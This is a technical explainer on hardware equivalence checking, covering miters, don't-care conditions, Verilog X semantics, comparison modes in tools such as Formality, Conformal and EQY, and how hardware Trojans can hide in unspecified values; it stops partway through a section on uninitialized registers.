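# Don't-Care Conditions, Unknown Values and Unreachable States in Hardware Equivalence Checking

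## What an equivalence check proves and where it permits any behavior

In formal equivalence checking, a step in digital chip design, a program takes two descriptions of a circuit and either proves that they behave alike or finds an input on which they differ. Chip makers need this step because the circuit they manufacture is several translations away from the one their engineers wrote. Engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code in languages such as Verilog. They name the registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next, and describe the logic that computes new register contents from old contents and inputs. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of connected logic gates, which other tools then arrange on silicon.

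Errors can enter at every stage. Synthesis tools have bugs, and engineers often patch a netlist by hand late in a project. Rerunning the old simulation tests on the netlist is slow and finds only errors that the tests exercise. An equivalence check covers every input within its scope. It compares the RTL, which is the reference (called golden in some tools), with the netlist, which is the implementation (revised). *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026), which presents its own open-source checker, lists Synopsys Formality and Cadence Conformal as the commercial tools for this comparison, and ABC and Yosys EQY among the open-source ones.

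An equivalence check requires the implementation to match the reference only where the reference specifies a result. Some inputs have no specified output, some register contents never occur, and some internal values have no effect on the chip's outputs. The implementation can behave in any way in these cases and still pass.

### The miter

To compare two designs, a checker builds a third circuit around them, the miter. It connects both designs to the same inputs. It then pairs each output of the reference with the corresponding output of the implementation and feeds each pair into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. An OR gate collects the results. For a reference g and an implementation f with n outputs each, the miter computes

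m(i) = (f₁(i) XOR g₁(i)) OR … OR (fₙ(i) XOR gₙ(i)).

If m(i) = 1, the designs differ on input i. A SAT solver, a program that searches for 0s and 1s that make a logical formula true, can therefore compare the designs by searching for an input that makes m equal to 1. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the designs are equivalent. If it finds one, an engineer can replay this counterexample to locate the bug.

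Large miters are too hard to solve in one piece, so checkers shrink them first. According to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025), the most common method is sweeping. The checker runs random inputs through the miter and records which internal signals match on all of them. It then tries to prove each matching pair equal, working from the inputs towards the outputs, and each proof simplifies the later ones.

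Two designs can pass an equivalence check without resembling each other. Zhu and colleagues compared a bubble sort written in C++ with a bitonic sort written in the hardware language Chisel, and the solver proved them equivalent. When the researchers changed one sort to descending order, the solver returned a counterexample. They also compared a dot product written in PyTorch with a gate-level netlist. The two were equivalent with 8-bit outputs but not with 32-bit outputs, because the hardware extended the sign of its intermediate results in a way the PyTorch version did not. The 8-bit proof was sound, but it did not establish equivalence at other output widths.

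### Registers, reset and reachable states

A circuit with registers is harder to compare because its output depends on what happened in earlier cycles. The usual solution is a combinational check, described in *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003), a paper from the chip designer ARM. The checker matches the inputs, outputs and registers of the two designs, then compares the logic that drives each matched pair of registers or outputs, one pair at a time. It treats the current contents of the registers as free inputs, so it covers every combination of 0s and 1s and doesn't need to consider earlier cycles.

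This works as long as the registers correspond, but synthesis tools sometimes move registers, an optimization called retiming. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) gives an example in which two registers a and b feed an AND gate. A tool can move both across the gate and merge them into one register c, which stores the result of the AND. A combinational check then has no register to match with c. A sequential check can still compare the designs because it follows their behavior from reset. The paper models a circuit as inputs, outputs and state bits, with an initial value and a next-state function for each state bit and an output function for each output. The sequential miter contains the registers of both designs and starts each from its initial value. The designs are equivalent if the miter's output stays at 0 for every possible sequence of inputs.

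That definition relies on reachable states, which are the register settings a circuit can enter from reset under permitted inputs. A four-bit register that repeatedly counts from 0 to 9 has 16 possible settings, ten of them reachable. Suppose two versions of this counter agree on those ten but differ at 12, where one moves on to 13 and the other returns to 0. A combinational check reports a mismatch because it covers all 16 settings. A sequential check passes the pair because no input sequence brings either counter to 12. The sequential check is more powerful, but it allows differences in unreachable states that the combinational check rejects. Allowing them is correct as long as the hardware stays in its reachable states, which a disturbance on the power supply or clock may prevent.

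A checker usually looks for an invariant rather than listing the reachable states one by one. An invariant is a statement about the registers that is true at reset, stays true after every clock step and implies that the outputs agree. In the retiming example, it is c = a AND b. Finding an invariant can be very hard. Seufert and Scholl note that combinational checking is coNP-complete, whereas general sequential checking is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder. A single input pattern can expose a combinational mismatch, but exposing a sequential mismatch may take an extremely long input sequence. Some tools therefore check only a limited number of clock cycles. EquivFusion copies the circuit once for each of k cycles and compares the copies, which proves equivalence only for those k cycles.

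Property checking examines one design instead of comparing two. An engineer states a rule, for example that the counter never holds a value above 9, and the tool proves that the rule holds in every state reachable under stated assumptions. A property check can find a mistake in the reference itself if someone thought to state the rule it breaks, whereas an equivalence check passes an implementation that reproduces the mistake.

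### Conformance and the 4.4 trillion decoders

When the reference leaves outputs open, "equivalence" is no longer quite the right word. Let R be the specification, written as a relation: the set of all pairs (i, o) in which o is an output allowed for the input i. An implementation f conforms to the specification if

(i, f(i)) ∈ R for every input i.

For a circuit with registers, i and o stand for whole sequences. *Functional Synthesis via Input-Output Separation* (2018), a paper on deriving functions from logical specifications, uses essentially this definition, restricted to inputs for which R allows at least one output. If R allows exactly one output for each input, conformance is the same as equivalence. Otherwise, the number of conforming functions is the product, over all inputs, of the number of outputs R allows for each.

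That product grows quickly even for a small display decoder, which takes a four-bit code for a digit and switches the seven segments of a numeric display on or off. Four bits give 16 codes, but there are only ten digits, so the specification fixes the outputs for codes 0 to 9 and leaves codes 10 to 15 open. Each of the six open codes has seven free output bits, which makes 42 in all. Therefore 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, different decoders conform to the specification, and all of them show the ten digits correctly.

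Designers want this freedom because it saves hardware. Take the lower-left segment, which lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8. Call the four code bits d, c, b and a, from highest to lowest. If the designer insists that the segment stay dark for the six spare codes, the smallest two-level formula is

(NOT a AND NOT b AND NOT c) OR (NOT a AND b AND NOT d).

With the spare codes left open, a shorter one will do:

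(NOT a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT c).

The logic no longer uses bit d. The segment now lights up for codes 10 and 14 and stays dark for 11, 12, 13 and 15, a pattern nobody chose. Smaller logic takes less area and often switches faster and draws less power.

Open values can save substantial area in real designs. When Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, replaced every open value in the control unit of a cryptographic processor with 0, the area of that block grew by almost 8%. Turpin grants that open values can reduce the logic well, but observes that they sometimes fail to produce the minimal result designers expect, and he argues that the risk of an undetected bug outweighs the general gain. He advises designers to tune the few slow paths by hand and to keep open values only where someone has proved that the circuit never reaches them. The two positions are compatible,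 because an 8% saving in one block is worth a significant amount of money on a mass-produced chip but may still be worth less than the cost of a faulty batch.

The figure of 2⁴² also understates the freedom, because it counts only decoders that read nothing except the four code bits. A conforming decoder may read other nearby signals as well. If a nearby wire carries one bit of a secret key, the decoder can copy that bit to a segment whenever the code is 12 and still conform, because R allows any output at 12 whatever the key is. Fern makes the general point that RTL with open values stands for many valid netlists, and that a netlist has to match only one of them. She therefore calls the comparison conformance checking.

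### Three kinds of don't care

A "don't care" is a case in which a value does not matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *Why You Should Care About Don’t Cares*, based on where the freedom to choose the value comes from.

An external don't care is a case for which the specification allows any output, like the decoder's spare codes. Suppose the specification for a single gate requires 0 on input 00 and 1 on inputs 01 and 10, but doesn't specify an output for 11. An OR gate and an XOR gate both conform, although the OR gate outputs 1 on 11 and the XOR gate outputs 0. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the RSA cipher requires an odd key, so a designer may leave the result for an even key unspecified.

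A satisfiability don't care is a combination of values that can never appear at the inputs of an internal gate. A multiplexer has one. This common circuit passes on a when a select signal s is 1, and b when s is 0:

y = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b).

Since s cannot be both 1 and 0, the two bracketed terms are never both 1, so the OR gate never receives the input 11. An engineer could replace the OR gate with an XOR gate without changing y for any input.

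An observability don't care is a condition under which the value of an internal signal cannot affect any output. In the multiplexer, for example, y equals a when s is 1, so b has no effect on y. If another gate in the chip produces b, and b feeds nothing else, that gate may output any value while s is 1.

The swap from OR to XOR shows why the origin of a don't care matters in equivalence checking. With the external don't care, the swap changes the circuit's output on 11, and the check passes only because the reference doesn't specify an output for that input. A more complete specification would expose the change. Inside the multiplexer, the same swap changes no output on any input, so the two versions are strictly equivalent and completing the specification would make no difference. Hu and colleagues trace such internal don't cares to signals that branch and later meet again, as s does in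 the multiplexer, and point out that these don't cares are common even in fully specified designs.

*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) examined small pieces of logic cut from well-known benchmark circuits. On average, 4.4 of the 16 possible input patterns could never occur in pieces with four inputs, 11.3 of 32 in those with five, and 27.1 of 64 in those with six, so the share rises from about a quarter to more than two fifths. The figures for a modern processor may differ, but impossible patterns are clearly common in logic circuits.

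Optimization tools routinely exploit this. *Interconnect-Aware Logic Resynthesis for Multi-Die FPGAs* (2026) deals with reprogrammable chips assembled from several pieces of silicon, where wires between the pieces are scarce. In its worked example, a gate computes a XOR d, and the signal a arrives from another piece. A local signal Y equals a whenever two other signals, b and c, agree, and the cases where they disagree are don't cares. The tool therefore substitutes Y for a. The new gate differs from the old one in eight of the 16 rows of its truth table, all of them don't-care rows, and the circuit needs one wire between pieces instead of two. A good optimizer should make such changes, so a checker cannot treat a change in a don't-care row as a sign of tampering.

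### The two meanings of X

Verilog uses the symbol X for open values, but also for other purposes. A real wire carries a continuous voltage, which counts as 0 when low and 1 when high, with an undefined band in between. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (2026) explains that hardware languages therefore supplement 0 and 1 with Z, for a wire that nothing drives, and X, for a value that is undefined, unknown, uninitialized or in conflict. *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* (2025) says that X serves "a multitude of purposes", and Sutherland, in *I’m Still In Love With My X!*, lists eleven situations in which a simulator produces one, from unconnected inputs to timing violations.

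The two meanings of X that matter most for equivalence checking are "unknown", which is how a simulator treats it, and "choose 0 or 1", which is how a synthesis tool treats an X that the designer assigns. The second meaning makes assigning X the usual way to write an external don't care in RTL. Fern also distinguishes X values by when they are resolved. If the designer wrote the X, or left out a case so that the language supplies one, synthesis fixes the value, which is then visible in the netlist. An X from a register without a reset value may remain unknown until the finished chip is running.

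Simulators calculate with X, a value that no wire in a working chip carries, and their rules sometimes give results that hardware would not. In X-optimism, the simulator turns an unknown into a definite value that the hardware may not have. The standard example is Verilog's "if" statement, which takes the "else" branch when its condition is X, as though the condition were false. X-pessimism is the opposite error, in which the simulator reports an unknown where the hardware has a definite value. The expression a AND NOT a is 0 for either value of a, but a simulator that starts with a = X computes NOT X = X and then X AND X = X, because it doesn't track that both X's come from the same wire.

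The multiplexer displays both errors. Sutherland compares an "if" statement that selects a or b with a version of the same circuit built from gates, while the select signal is X:

| a | b | "if" statement in RTL | Simulated gates | Actual silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

In the two middle rows, the "if" statement is optimistic: it yields only one of the two values silicon could produce, so the other goes untested. In the last row, the gates are pessimistic. Sutherland defines optimism more broadly, to include any step from an unknown input to a known result, even a correct one. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is, and a simulator that gave an unknown output here could not reset many ordinary circuits.

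Formal tools can avoid these errors by trying both 0 and 1 for an X. Turpin calls this the ideal meaning of X and warns that a simulator built on it could become much slower. An equivalence checker's result depends on which X's it tries. A consistency comparison accepts any implementation value where the reference has an X, while the stricter equality comparison also requires both designs to have the same don't cares. Consistency is the natural choice for comparing RTL with a netlist, since a netlist has no X assignments left. Consistency is the same relation as R, with an X for every bit that R leaves free.

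### Hardware Trojans inside and outside the specification

A hardware Trojan is malicious logic added to a circuit design or chip. According to Fern, the industry offers many opportunities to add one. A modern design can contain several hundred modules, some from outside suppliers, and it passes through complex software and companies in several countries before it is manufactured. A supplier, a rogue employee or a compromised design tool could add a Trojan to the RTL or the netlist.

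Most Trojans in the research literature break the specification but stay hidden because they rarely trigger. The circuit misbehaves, for instance by corrupting an encryption, only after a counter has run for thousands of cycles or when a comparator detects one particular value on a bus. Random tests will almost certainly miss a trigger that needs one exact 128-bit value. In an equivalence check, if someone added the Trojan to the netlist and the reference is clean, the triggering value is an input on which the miter outputs 1. A solver that completes its search must find either that value or another difference. However, the proof has to extend to the moment of the trigger, which a comparison over a few clock cycles may not do. The reference also has to be free of the Trojan, since a netlist made from infected RTL will match that RTL.

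Fern's thesis describes Trojans that never violate the specification because they change signals only in cases where it allows any value. Such a Trojan needs no rare trigger in those cases and can be active for much of a chip's working life. The decoder that shows a key bit at code 12 is a simple example. Fern argues that no test of the specified behavior can expose such a Trojan, even if the test runs through every possible input sequence. A perfect sequential equivalence checker that compares the design with the original RTL cannot expose it either, because there is no violation to find. She distinguishes these Trojans, which alter logic functions, from others that leave every existing function intact and leak secrets through physical side effects such as power consumption. A comparison of logic cannot detect those Trojans either.

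Hu and colleagues place a Trojan behind internal don't cares instead, where the altered design is logically equivalent to the clean one. A designer can block Fern's Trojans by replacing the X's they depend on with fixed values and checking the netlist against this stricter reference, though doing so adds some area. This does not block a Trojan that relies on a pattern the circuit's own wiring rules out.

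Most free values are harmless, and fixing all of them would lose the savings that designers wanted. Fern identifies the dangerous ones by checking whether changing a free value can change an attacker-observable signal, meaning one an attacker can read, such as a chip output or a register visible to software. If it can, a Trojan could replace the free value with a secret and leak it through that signal; otherwise, the free value cannot leak a secret by that route.

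## ARM's hidden bugs: how comparison modes treat X

Free values can hide ordinary design mistakes as well as Trojans. Turpin collected examples of such mistakes at ARM, which licenses its processor designs to other companies. Those companies synthesize the same RTL with different tools and tool versions, and each run may assign different values to the X's. A design that has worked for years can therefore break after a tool update, even if nobody has changed the RTL.

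The examples are simplified versions of real problems, small enough to check by hand. They prove that a bug can pass both simulation and an equivalence check, but Turpin gives no counts of how often this happens. His main concern was that a designer would assign an X as a don't care and a later "if" statement would read it optimistically. He writes that ARM investigated this possibility even though no netlist had shown the problem. Another bug he describes got into a real design, but ARM caught it before the design shipped.

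### A test that passes only in simulation

Turpin's main example has two inputs, i1 and i2, and two outputs, o1 and o2. When i1 is 1, o1 copies i2. When i1 is 0, the designer assigns X to o1. An "if" statement then sets o2 to 0 if o1 is 1, and otherwise copies i2 to o2. Its toggle test checks only that each output can take both values.

The X stands for two separate don't cares, Xa when i2 is 0 and Xb when i2 is 1.

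| i1 | i2 | o1 in RTL simulation | o2 in RTL simulation | o2 in netlists with Xb = 0 | o2 in netlists with Xb = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X (Xa) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | X (Xb) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In simulation, o2 reaches 1 only in the second row. In that row, o1 is X, so the "if" statement takes its "else" branch and o2 copies the 1 on i2. Both outputs toggle and the test passes.

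A synthesis tool can fill in Xa and Xb in four ways. If both are 0, o1 becomes i1 AND i2. If only Xb is 1, o1 is i2. If only Xa is 1, o1 is 1 exactly when i1 and i2 are equal, and if both are 1, o1 becomes (NOT i1) OR i2. Xa doesn't affect o2, because i2 is 0 in Xa's row and o2 is therefore 0 either way. If Xb is 1, however, o2 is always 0, so the two netlists with Xb = 1 fail the toggle test. According to Turpin, Synopsys' synthesis tool chooses one of these two, o1 = i2, which takes the least logic.

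More simulation of the RTL would not help, since the test already covers all four input combinations. The default equivalence checks in 2003 didn't help either, because Formality and Conformal both reported the RTL and the netlist as equivalent. That result was correct under the rules of synthesis. The RTL leaves o1 unspecified on input 01, and therefore o2 as well, so the synthesis tool was allowed to make a choice that had not come up in simulation.

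Code coverage, a record of which lines the tests have exercised, can mislead in the same way. In another of Turpin's examples, a signal w1 is X while i1 is 0, and w2 is the inverse of w1. The code has one branch for w1 = 1, one for w2 = 1 and a final branch for neither. The final branch can never run in hardware, where one of the two signals is always 1, but it runs in simulation when both are X. The coverage report then lists the unreachable branch as tested and the two reachable ones as untested.

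### Three ways to compare an X

An equivalence checker needs a rule for the X's on each side. For one output bit, let G(i) be the set of values that the reference permits on input i, and F(i) the set that the implementation permits. Each set is {0}, {1} or, for an X, {0, 1}. The rules in use at the time require the following for every input i:

- Consistency comparison: F(i) ⊆ G(i). The implementation permits nothing that the reference forbids.
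- Equality comparison: F(i) = G(i). Both designs also have the same don't cares.
- X free on both sides: F(i) ∩ G(i) ≠ ∅. The designs need only one permitted value in common.

| Reference | Implementation | Consistency | Equality | X free on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | the same value | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 or 1 | the opposite value | fail | fail | fail |
| X | 0 or 1 | pass | fail | pass |
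| X | X | pass | pass | pass |
| 0 or 1 | X | fail | fail | pass |

Whether two designs are consistent can depend on which one is the reference. Synopsys' *Formality User Guide* (2007) gives an example. Design B outputs the OR of its two input bits. Design A does the same except on input 11, where it outputs X. The comparison passes with A as the reference and B as the implementation, but fails when they are swapped, because the implementation then outputs X where the reference outputs 1.

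Conformal, then a Verplex product, left X's free in both designs by default. This is harmless when the implementation is a netlist, because a netlist has no X assignments. But engineers also compare RTL with RTL, for instance after rewriting a module or translating it into another language. ARM first noticed the problem when it compared a Verilog design with its VHDL translation.

Synopsys' two designs show the danger. Suppose an engineer mistakenly replaces B, the OR gate, with A. A comparison with X free on both sides passes, because the X in A matches the 1 in B. A synthesis tool then resolves the X to 0, which turns the circuit into an XOR gate, and the comparison of A with this netlist also passes. The chip then outputs 0 on an input for which the original design required 1.

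Consistency rules this out because the subset relation is transitive. If A permits every value the netlist permits, and B permits every value A permits, then the netlist conforms to B. Sharing a value is not transitive, because X shares a value with 0 and with 1, but 0 and 1 share none. Turpin's rule is that a comparison must never accept an implementation with more reachable X assignments than its reference.

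Consistency checking misses the toggle bug even when comparing two RTL designs. If an engineer replaced the X with i2 by hand, the new RTL would pass a consistency check against the old RTL, although o2 would be stuck at 0. Rerunning the toggle test on the new RTL would at least expose the change, because no X would remain to distort the simulation.

### Differences that equality comparison misses

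An equality comparison is stricter, but simulation and hardware can still disagree. Turpin's next example involves a register and Verilog's "casex" statement, which compares a value with a list of patterns in order and treats an X in a pattern as a wildcard. It also treats an X in the value as a wildcard, which many designers do not expect.

In the example, an eight-bit register receives either eight 0s or two 1s followed by six X's. In the next cycle, a casex statement reads the register and sets an output to 1 if the value matches one of four patterns, the last of which is 11001100, and to 0 otherwise. In simulation, stored X's match anything, so a value of two 1s and six X's matches the fourth pattern and the output is 1. In hardware, synthesis has replaced the six X's with fixed bits. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to do this, only 001100 matches the pattern. The other 63, including the obvious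 choice of six 0s, give 0.

A consistency comparison reports full equivalence. An equality comparison reports differences at the inputs of the six register bits that received an X, but it passes the output. The check is combinational, so it compares the logic on each side of the register separately. The output logic is the same in both designs, and the comparison does not link an X entering the register to the value that leaves it one cycle later. Turpin warns that an engineer who sees a passing output may dismiss the six failures. He advises designers never to use casex.

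In another example, equivalence checking misses the discrepancy between simulation and netlist at every point and in every mode. A designer describes an AND gate with a "case" statement that lists only the outputs for the four input combinations of 0 and 1. When one input is X, the simulator finds no matching line and keeps the previous output. If that output was 1 and the inputs are now 0 and X, simulation shows 1, but an AND gate with a 0 on one input must output 0, so every possible netlist differs from the simulation. An equivalence checker tries the X as 0 and as 1, finds a matching line each time and correctly reports that the code describes an AND gate. The only remedy is a coding rule that requires a default line that outputs X, so that the unknown remains visible.

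The bug that got into a real design came from a synthesis directive, in code that contains no X. The circuit uses four select bits to choose one of four values for HSIZE, a signal on ARM's AHB bus that encodes the size of a data transfer. The designer had added "parallel_case", a comment that affects synthesis but not simulation, to specify that no two select bits are ever 1 together. Synthesis can then treat any combination with two or more 1s as a don't care and drop the logic that gives the first select bit priority over the rest.

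The promise was false because the first and fourth select bits could both be 1. When they were, the simulator followed the order of the code and set HSIZE to 10, while the netlist combined the two selected values, 10 and 01, with an OR and produced 11. An equivalence checker that follows the same directive accepts this netlist. ARM found the bug with a property check of the rule that HSIZE must stay below 11. The rule came from the bus and did not depend on how the designer had coded the selection, so it applied whether or not the promise held.

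### Equality first, then a proof

Turpin recommends starting every comparison in equality mode, including comparisons of RTL with a netlist. If the equality comparison passes, no further checking is needed. If it fails but a consistency comparison passes, engineers may accept that pass only after proving that the circuit never reaches the X's that caused the difference.

The toggle circuit shows why the first step is not enough on its own. In equality mode, the checker models the X as an extra input E that it can set to 0 or 1. On input 01 with E = 0, the reference outputs o1 = 0 and o2 = 1, but the synthesized netlist outputs o1 = 1 and o2 = 0, so the comparison finds the bug. It would also reject the two netlists in which o2 toggles correctly, because they output o2 = 1 on input 01, while the reference with E = 1 outputs o2 = 0. Each netlist gives one fixed output where the reference can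 give either, so some setting of E always exposes a difference. All four netlists fail at both o1 and o2, on the same inputs. The failure shows that a choice made in synthesis reaches an output, but not whether that choice is harmful.

For the same reason, equality can't distinguish an untampered netlist from one with a Trojan that uses a don't care. If somebody altered the netlist so that o1 carried a secret bit on input 00, the comparison would fail at o1, but it also fails there for the untampered netlist.

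Equality also raises false alarms about X's that the chip never reaches. For example, a circuit might pass on i0, i1 or i2 when its three select bits are 001, 010 or 100, and assign X for the other five patterns. The usual netlist combines each input with its select bit and outputs 0 for 000, so equality reports a mismatch with the X. This mismatch doesn't matter if the select bits come from registers that always hold exactly one 1, but a combinational checker still tests 000.

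Checking for equality shortens the list of X assignments that engineers need to examine. A design may contain many X assignments that can't influence any compared output or register, for example in the default line of a "case" statement that already covers every combination of 0s and 1s. These pass, so engineers can concentrate on the rest. As the casex example shows, they have to follow up failures at register inputs even when all the outputs pass.

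The decisive step is the reachability proof, which needs a property checker because it involves earlier clock cycles. Turpin used Averant's Solidify tool, which extracted the necessary rules from the RTL automatically. It sorted the code's branches by whether ordinary 0s and 1s could reach them. An X can stay in a branch that Solidify proved unreachable. Turpin classes reachable X's as dangerous until someone proves otherwise.

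A few reachable X's are harmless. In one of Turpin's examples, a state machine assigns X to a counter's next value while the machine is idle. The circuit reaches this X, but the counter loads a new value only when an enable signal is 1. An engineer can justify the X by proving that the enable signal is 0 whenever the machine is idle. Turpin wrote this rule in Verilog, where it would pass without being tested if the state were unknown, so the engineer must also show that no reachable X enters the state register. Fern's test for dangerous free values checks something similar.

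Proofs of this kind become slow when a design has many X's, because the tool has to try both values of each. On the ARM1136 processor core, ARM removed more than 5,500 X's before verification by letting a logic minimizer choose their values and writing the results back into the RTL. The check for unreachable code then took under two hours instead of a weekend. This approach keeps much of the hardware saving that motivated the X's, since an optimizer still picks the values. Engineers then simulate the same values that go into the chip, and a later tool version can't change them. The resulting RTL is harder to read, so Turpin suggests keeping the original table as a comment.

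Property checkers need the right settings too. Turpin found that some treated X by default as a simulator or a synthesis tool would, because this was faster. With that default, a checker could miss the bugs the proof was meant to rule out.

For teams without the time for proofs, he proposes a cruder test that replaces every X in the RTL with 1, reruns the simulations, and then repeats the process with 0. In the toggle circuit, only the run with 1s exposes the stuck output. The method needs only computer time, but it tries just two of what may be billions of combinations, so a pass is weak evidence of correctness. Simulators with X-propagation modes address the same problem by making an "if" statement propagate an unknown condition.

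### What the tools do now

Turpin's advice to change the default settings dates from 2003, and at least one of those defaults has changed since. Conformal now belongs to Cadence. A reply in *E Gates*, a thread from around 2007 on Cadence's user forum, describes a default in which X's in the reference are free, while the tool sets X's in the implementation to 0 or 1 to find a mismatch. An answer in a somewhat later thread, *Unmapped point (not-mapped) issue*, describes the same default, which is a consistency comparison. Conformal had therefore stopped using the unsafe mode by default, although the first reply warns that other settings can easily make the tool too loose.

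Formality kept the default that Turpin reported. In the 2007 manual, Synopsys makes consistency the standard mode, calls it adequate in most cases, and reserves equality for the rare exceptions. The Cadence forum reply goes further and advises against the strict mode for any comparison that involves a netlist. An earlier edition of the Formality manual gave similar advice, which Turpin criticized.

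Which side is right depends on what the engineer wants to know. Consistency is enough to show that synthesis implemented the RTL correctly. An engineer who also wants the chip to behave as it did in simulation needs more, and running equality mode first is a reasonable way to find where the chip and the simulation may differ. On a design with thousands of X's, though, that run will produce more failures than most teams would work through. Turpin's order makes most sense for a company that has already removed most of its reachable X's, as ARM had.

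It is hard to tell from outside whether the two commercial tools behave the same way today, because their current manuals do not appear to be public. Synopsys requires a customer account even for the technical papers on its product page, Synopsys' *formality equivalence checking*. A Chinese blog post, *Formality中的verification_set_undriven_signals变量*, reproduces a newer manual page, which mentions a 2021 release. It covers undriven signals (wires that nothing drives), a different source of unknown values. By default, Formality fails a comparison if an undriven wire in the reference controls a compared point. An automatic setup option relaxes this by treating such wires as Synopsys' synthesis tool does, so a team could loosen its check without intending to. The blogger advises engineers who use the option to restore the stricter setting afterwards.

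The open-source tools have public documentation. YosysHQ develops both Yosys, a synthesis tool with built-in comparison commands, and EQY, a separate equivalence checker. YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking* recommends using EQY, or the company's property checker SBY, for verification instead of using Yosys directly.

How Yosys treats X depends on the options the user sets. The command that builds a miter has a flag that lets an X in the reference match any value in the implementation, as YosysHQ's *miter* describes. The code change YosysHQ's *Fixed a bug in miter command* replaced the ordinary equality operator, which returns X when an operand is X, with one that treats X as a distinct value and matches it only with another X. The commands that prove pairs of signals equal model undefined values only if the user turns that option on, according to YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking*. YosysHQ's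 developers turned it on in one of their own tests when they added X's to the design, in the change *Include x bits in test of lhs dynamic part-select*.

One of these commands, equiv_induct, follows the circuits over several clock cycles. It proves that if two circuits have agreed for a number of cycles, four by default, they will not diverge afterwards. It does not prove that they agree in the first cycles after reset, so YosysHQ suggests using simulation to gain confidence that they do. Registers are most likely to hold unknown values in those cycles, so how the simulator treats X matters too.

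Even the developers of a checker can get the direction of the comparison wrong. Until a 2020 correction, the starting assumption in YosysHQ's *equiv_induct* command could count an undefined implementation bit as equal to a defined reference bit. The solver stores a meaningless 0 or 1 for an undefined bit, and the old code accepted the pair if that value happened to match the reference bit. This made the assumption too weak, so the error would tend to block valid proofs rather than let bad circuits pass.

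EQY works in a consistency-like mode by default. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains that every output sequence of the implementation must be compatible with the reference's output sequence for the same inputs. EQY evaluates the reference with three values, 0, 1 and X, and replaces each X in the implementation with an arbitrary 0 or 1. An X at a reference output then matches any implementation value. According to YosysHQ's *EQY Strategies*, switching off this handling of X may prevent proofs for circuits that contain don't cares or uninitialized registers.

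The three-valued reference is a shortcut. An exact check would have to show that, for every run of the implementation, some choice of values for the reference's X's reproduces it. Such "for every, there exists" problems are hard for solvers. With X as a third value, the reference has only one run for each input sequence, so the solver only has to search for a mismatch.

Under these rules, the 2003 toggle bug still passes. EQY's one departure from Verilog is that an "if" statement with an unknown condition yields X when its branches disagree, instead of taking the "else" branch. On input 01, the reference's o2 is therefore X, which matches the netlist's 0. Under Verilog's optimistic rule, the reference would output 1 and the check would expose the stuck signal. EQY accepts the netlist because its rule better describes what synthesis may do.

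Three-valued evaluation also loses information about how signals relate. In the toggle circuit, o1 and o2 always differ when i2 is 1, whichever value the X takes, but three-valued evaluation yields X for both outputs on input 01. A comparison of the outputs alone would therefore accept a netlist that sets both to 0. A property checker that tries 0 and 1 for each X can prove that the outputs differ in the reference, but the netlist might still violate that property. YosysHQ therefore advises checking such properties against the three-valued reading of the reference.

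To apply Turpin's remedy in EQY, an engineer can have Yosys replace the reference's X's with constants before the comparison, so that the netlist has to match those constants. Yosys can also simulate a reset sequence to get starting values for registers with unknown contents, but a register that the reset doesn't reach may still hold an X when the comparison begins.

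## The Toggle MUX Trojan: uninitialized values in simulation and in hardware

A register that isn't reset starts with an unknown value even if the code contains no explicit X. The value is set when the chip powers up and may differ between chips or between power-ups of the same chip, so an engineer can't tell from the netlist what the hardware will do.

### Unknown values that nobody wrote

In *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*, Zhao, Yan and Feng describe how their team at the chip maker Broadcom dealt with such values. They name registers without a reset as the most common source of X in RTL. Designers leave out resets to save area, simplify the wiring or meet timing targets. A register can also miss its reset by accident. For example, a synchronous reset takes effect only on a clock tick, so it does nothing if the clock is not running while the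 reset signal is on.

Some of these registers are harmless. For example, a register that loads a new input on every clock tick loses its unknown starting value after one tick. An accumulator never loses its unknown value, because it adds each input to its old contents. *Qihe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that analyzes Verilog code without simulating it. One of its analyses looks for missing resets, partly by tracing loops in which registers depend on their own earlier values. On 13 real designs, this analysis produced 110 reports, five of which developers have confirmed as bugs. The largest design, a system-on-chip with 1.8 million lines of code and about 64,000 registers, took 73 seconds to analyze and produced 50 of the reports, none of them confirmed. Unconfirmed reports may still be real bugs, but an engineer has to read many reports to find a few bugs.

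Memories are another source of X values. Their contents are unknown after power-up, and a simulator returns X for a read if any bit of the address is unknown. Some memory models also output X whenever the chip has not selected the memory. Verilog also returns X for an out-of-bounds array read, whereas many software languages would stop the program. In hardware, an out-of-bounds read returns whatever the synthesized logic selects.

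Power gating also introduces unknown values. A chip can save energy by switching off blocks it isn't using, and a simulator that follows the design's power specification sets every signal in a switched-off block to X until the power returns. Isolation cells at the block's outputs supply fixed values while it is off, and retention registers save their contents and restore them afterwards. If an isolation cell is missing, unknown values reach parts of the chip that are still running.

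Zhao and colleagues pay less attention to wires that nothing drives, because they expect a lint tool, which scans code for suspicious patterns, to find them easily. How easily they are found may depend on the tool. Broadcom used a commercial one, but four freely available lint tools cannot detect three undriven signals that Chen and colleagues found in open-source projects, all confirmed by developers.

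### A bug in the first clock cycle

Suppose a three-bit counter is at 7 when its enable signal becomes X for one cycle. The simulator treats the unknown condition as false, so the counter stays at 7. In the chip, the enable signal may be 1, in which case the counter rolls over to 0. Zhao and colleagues use this example to illustrate X-optimism. The same simulator rule hid a real bug they found in a power controller for a four-core processor.

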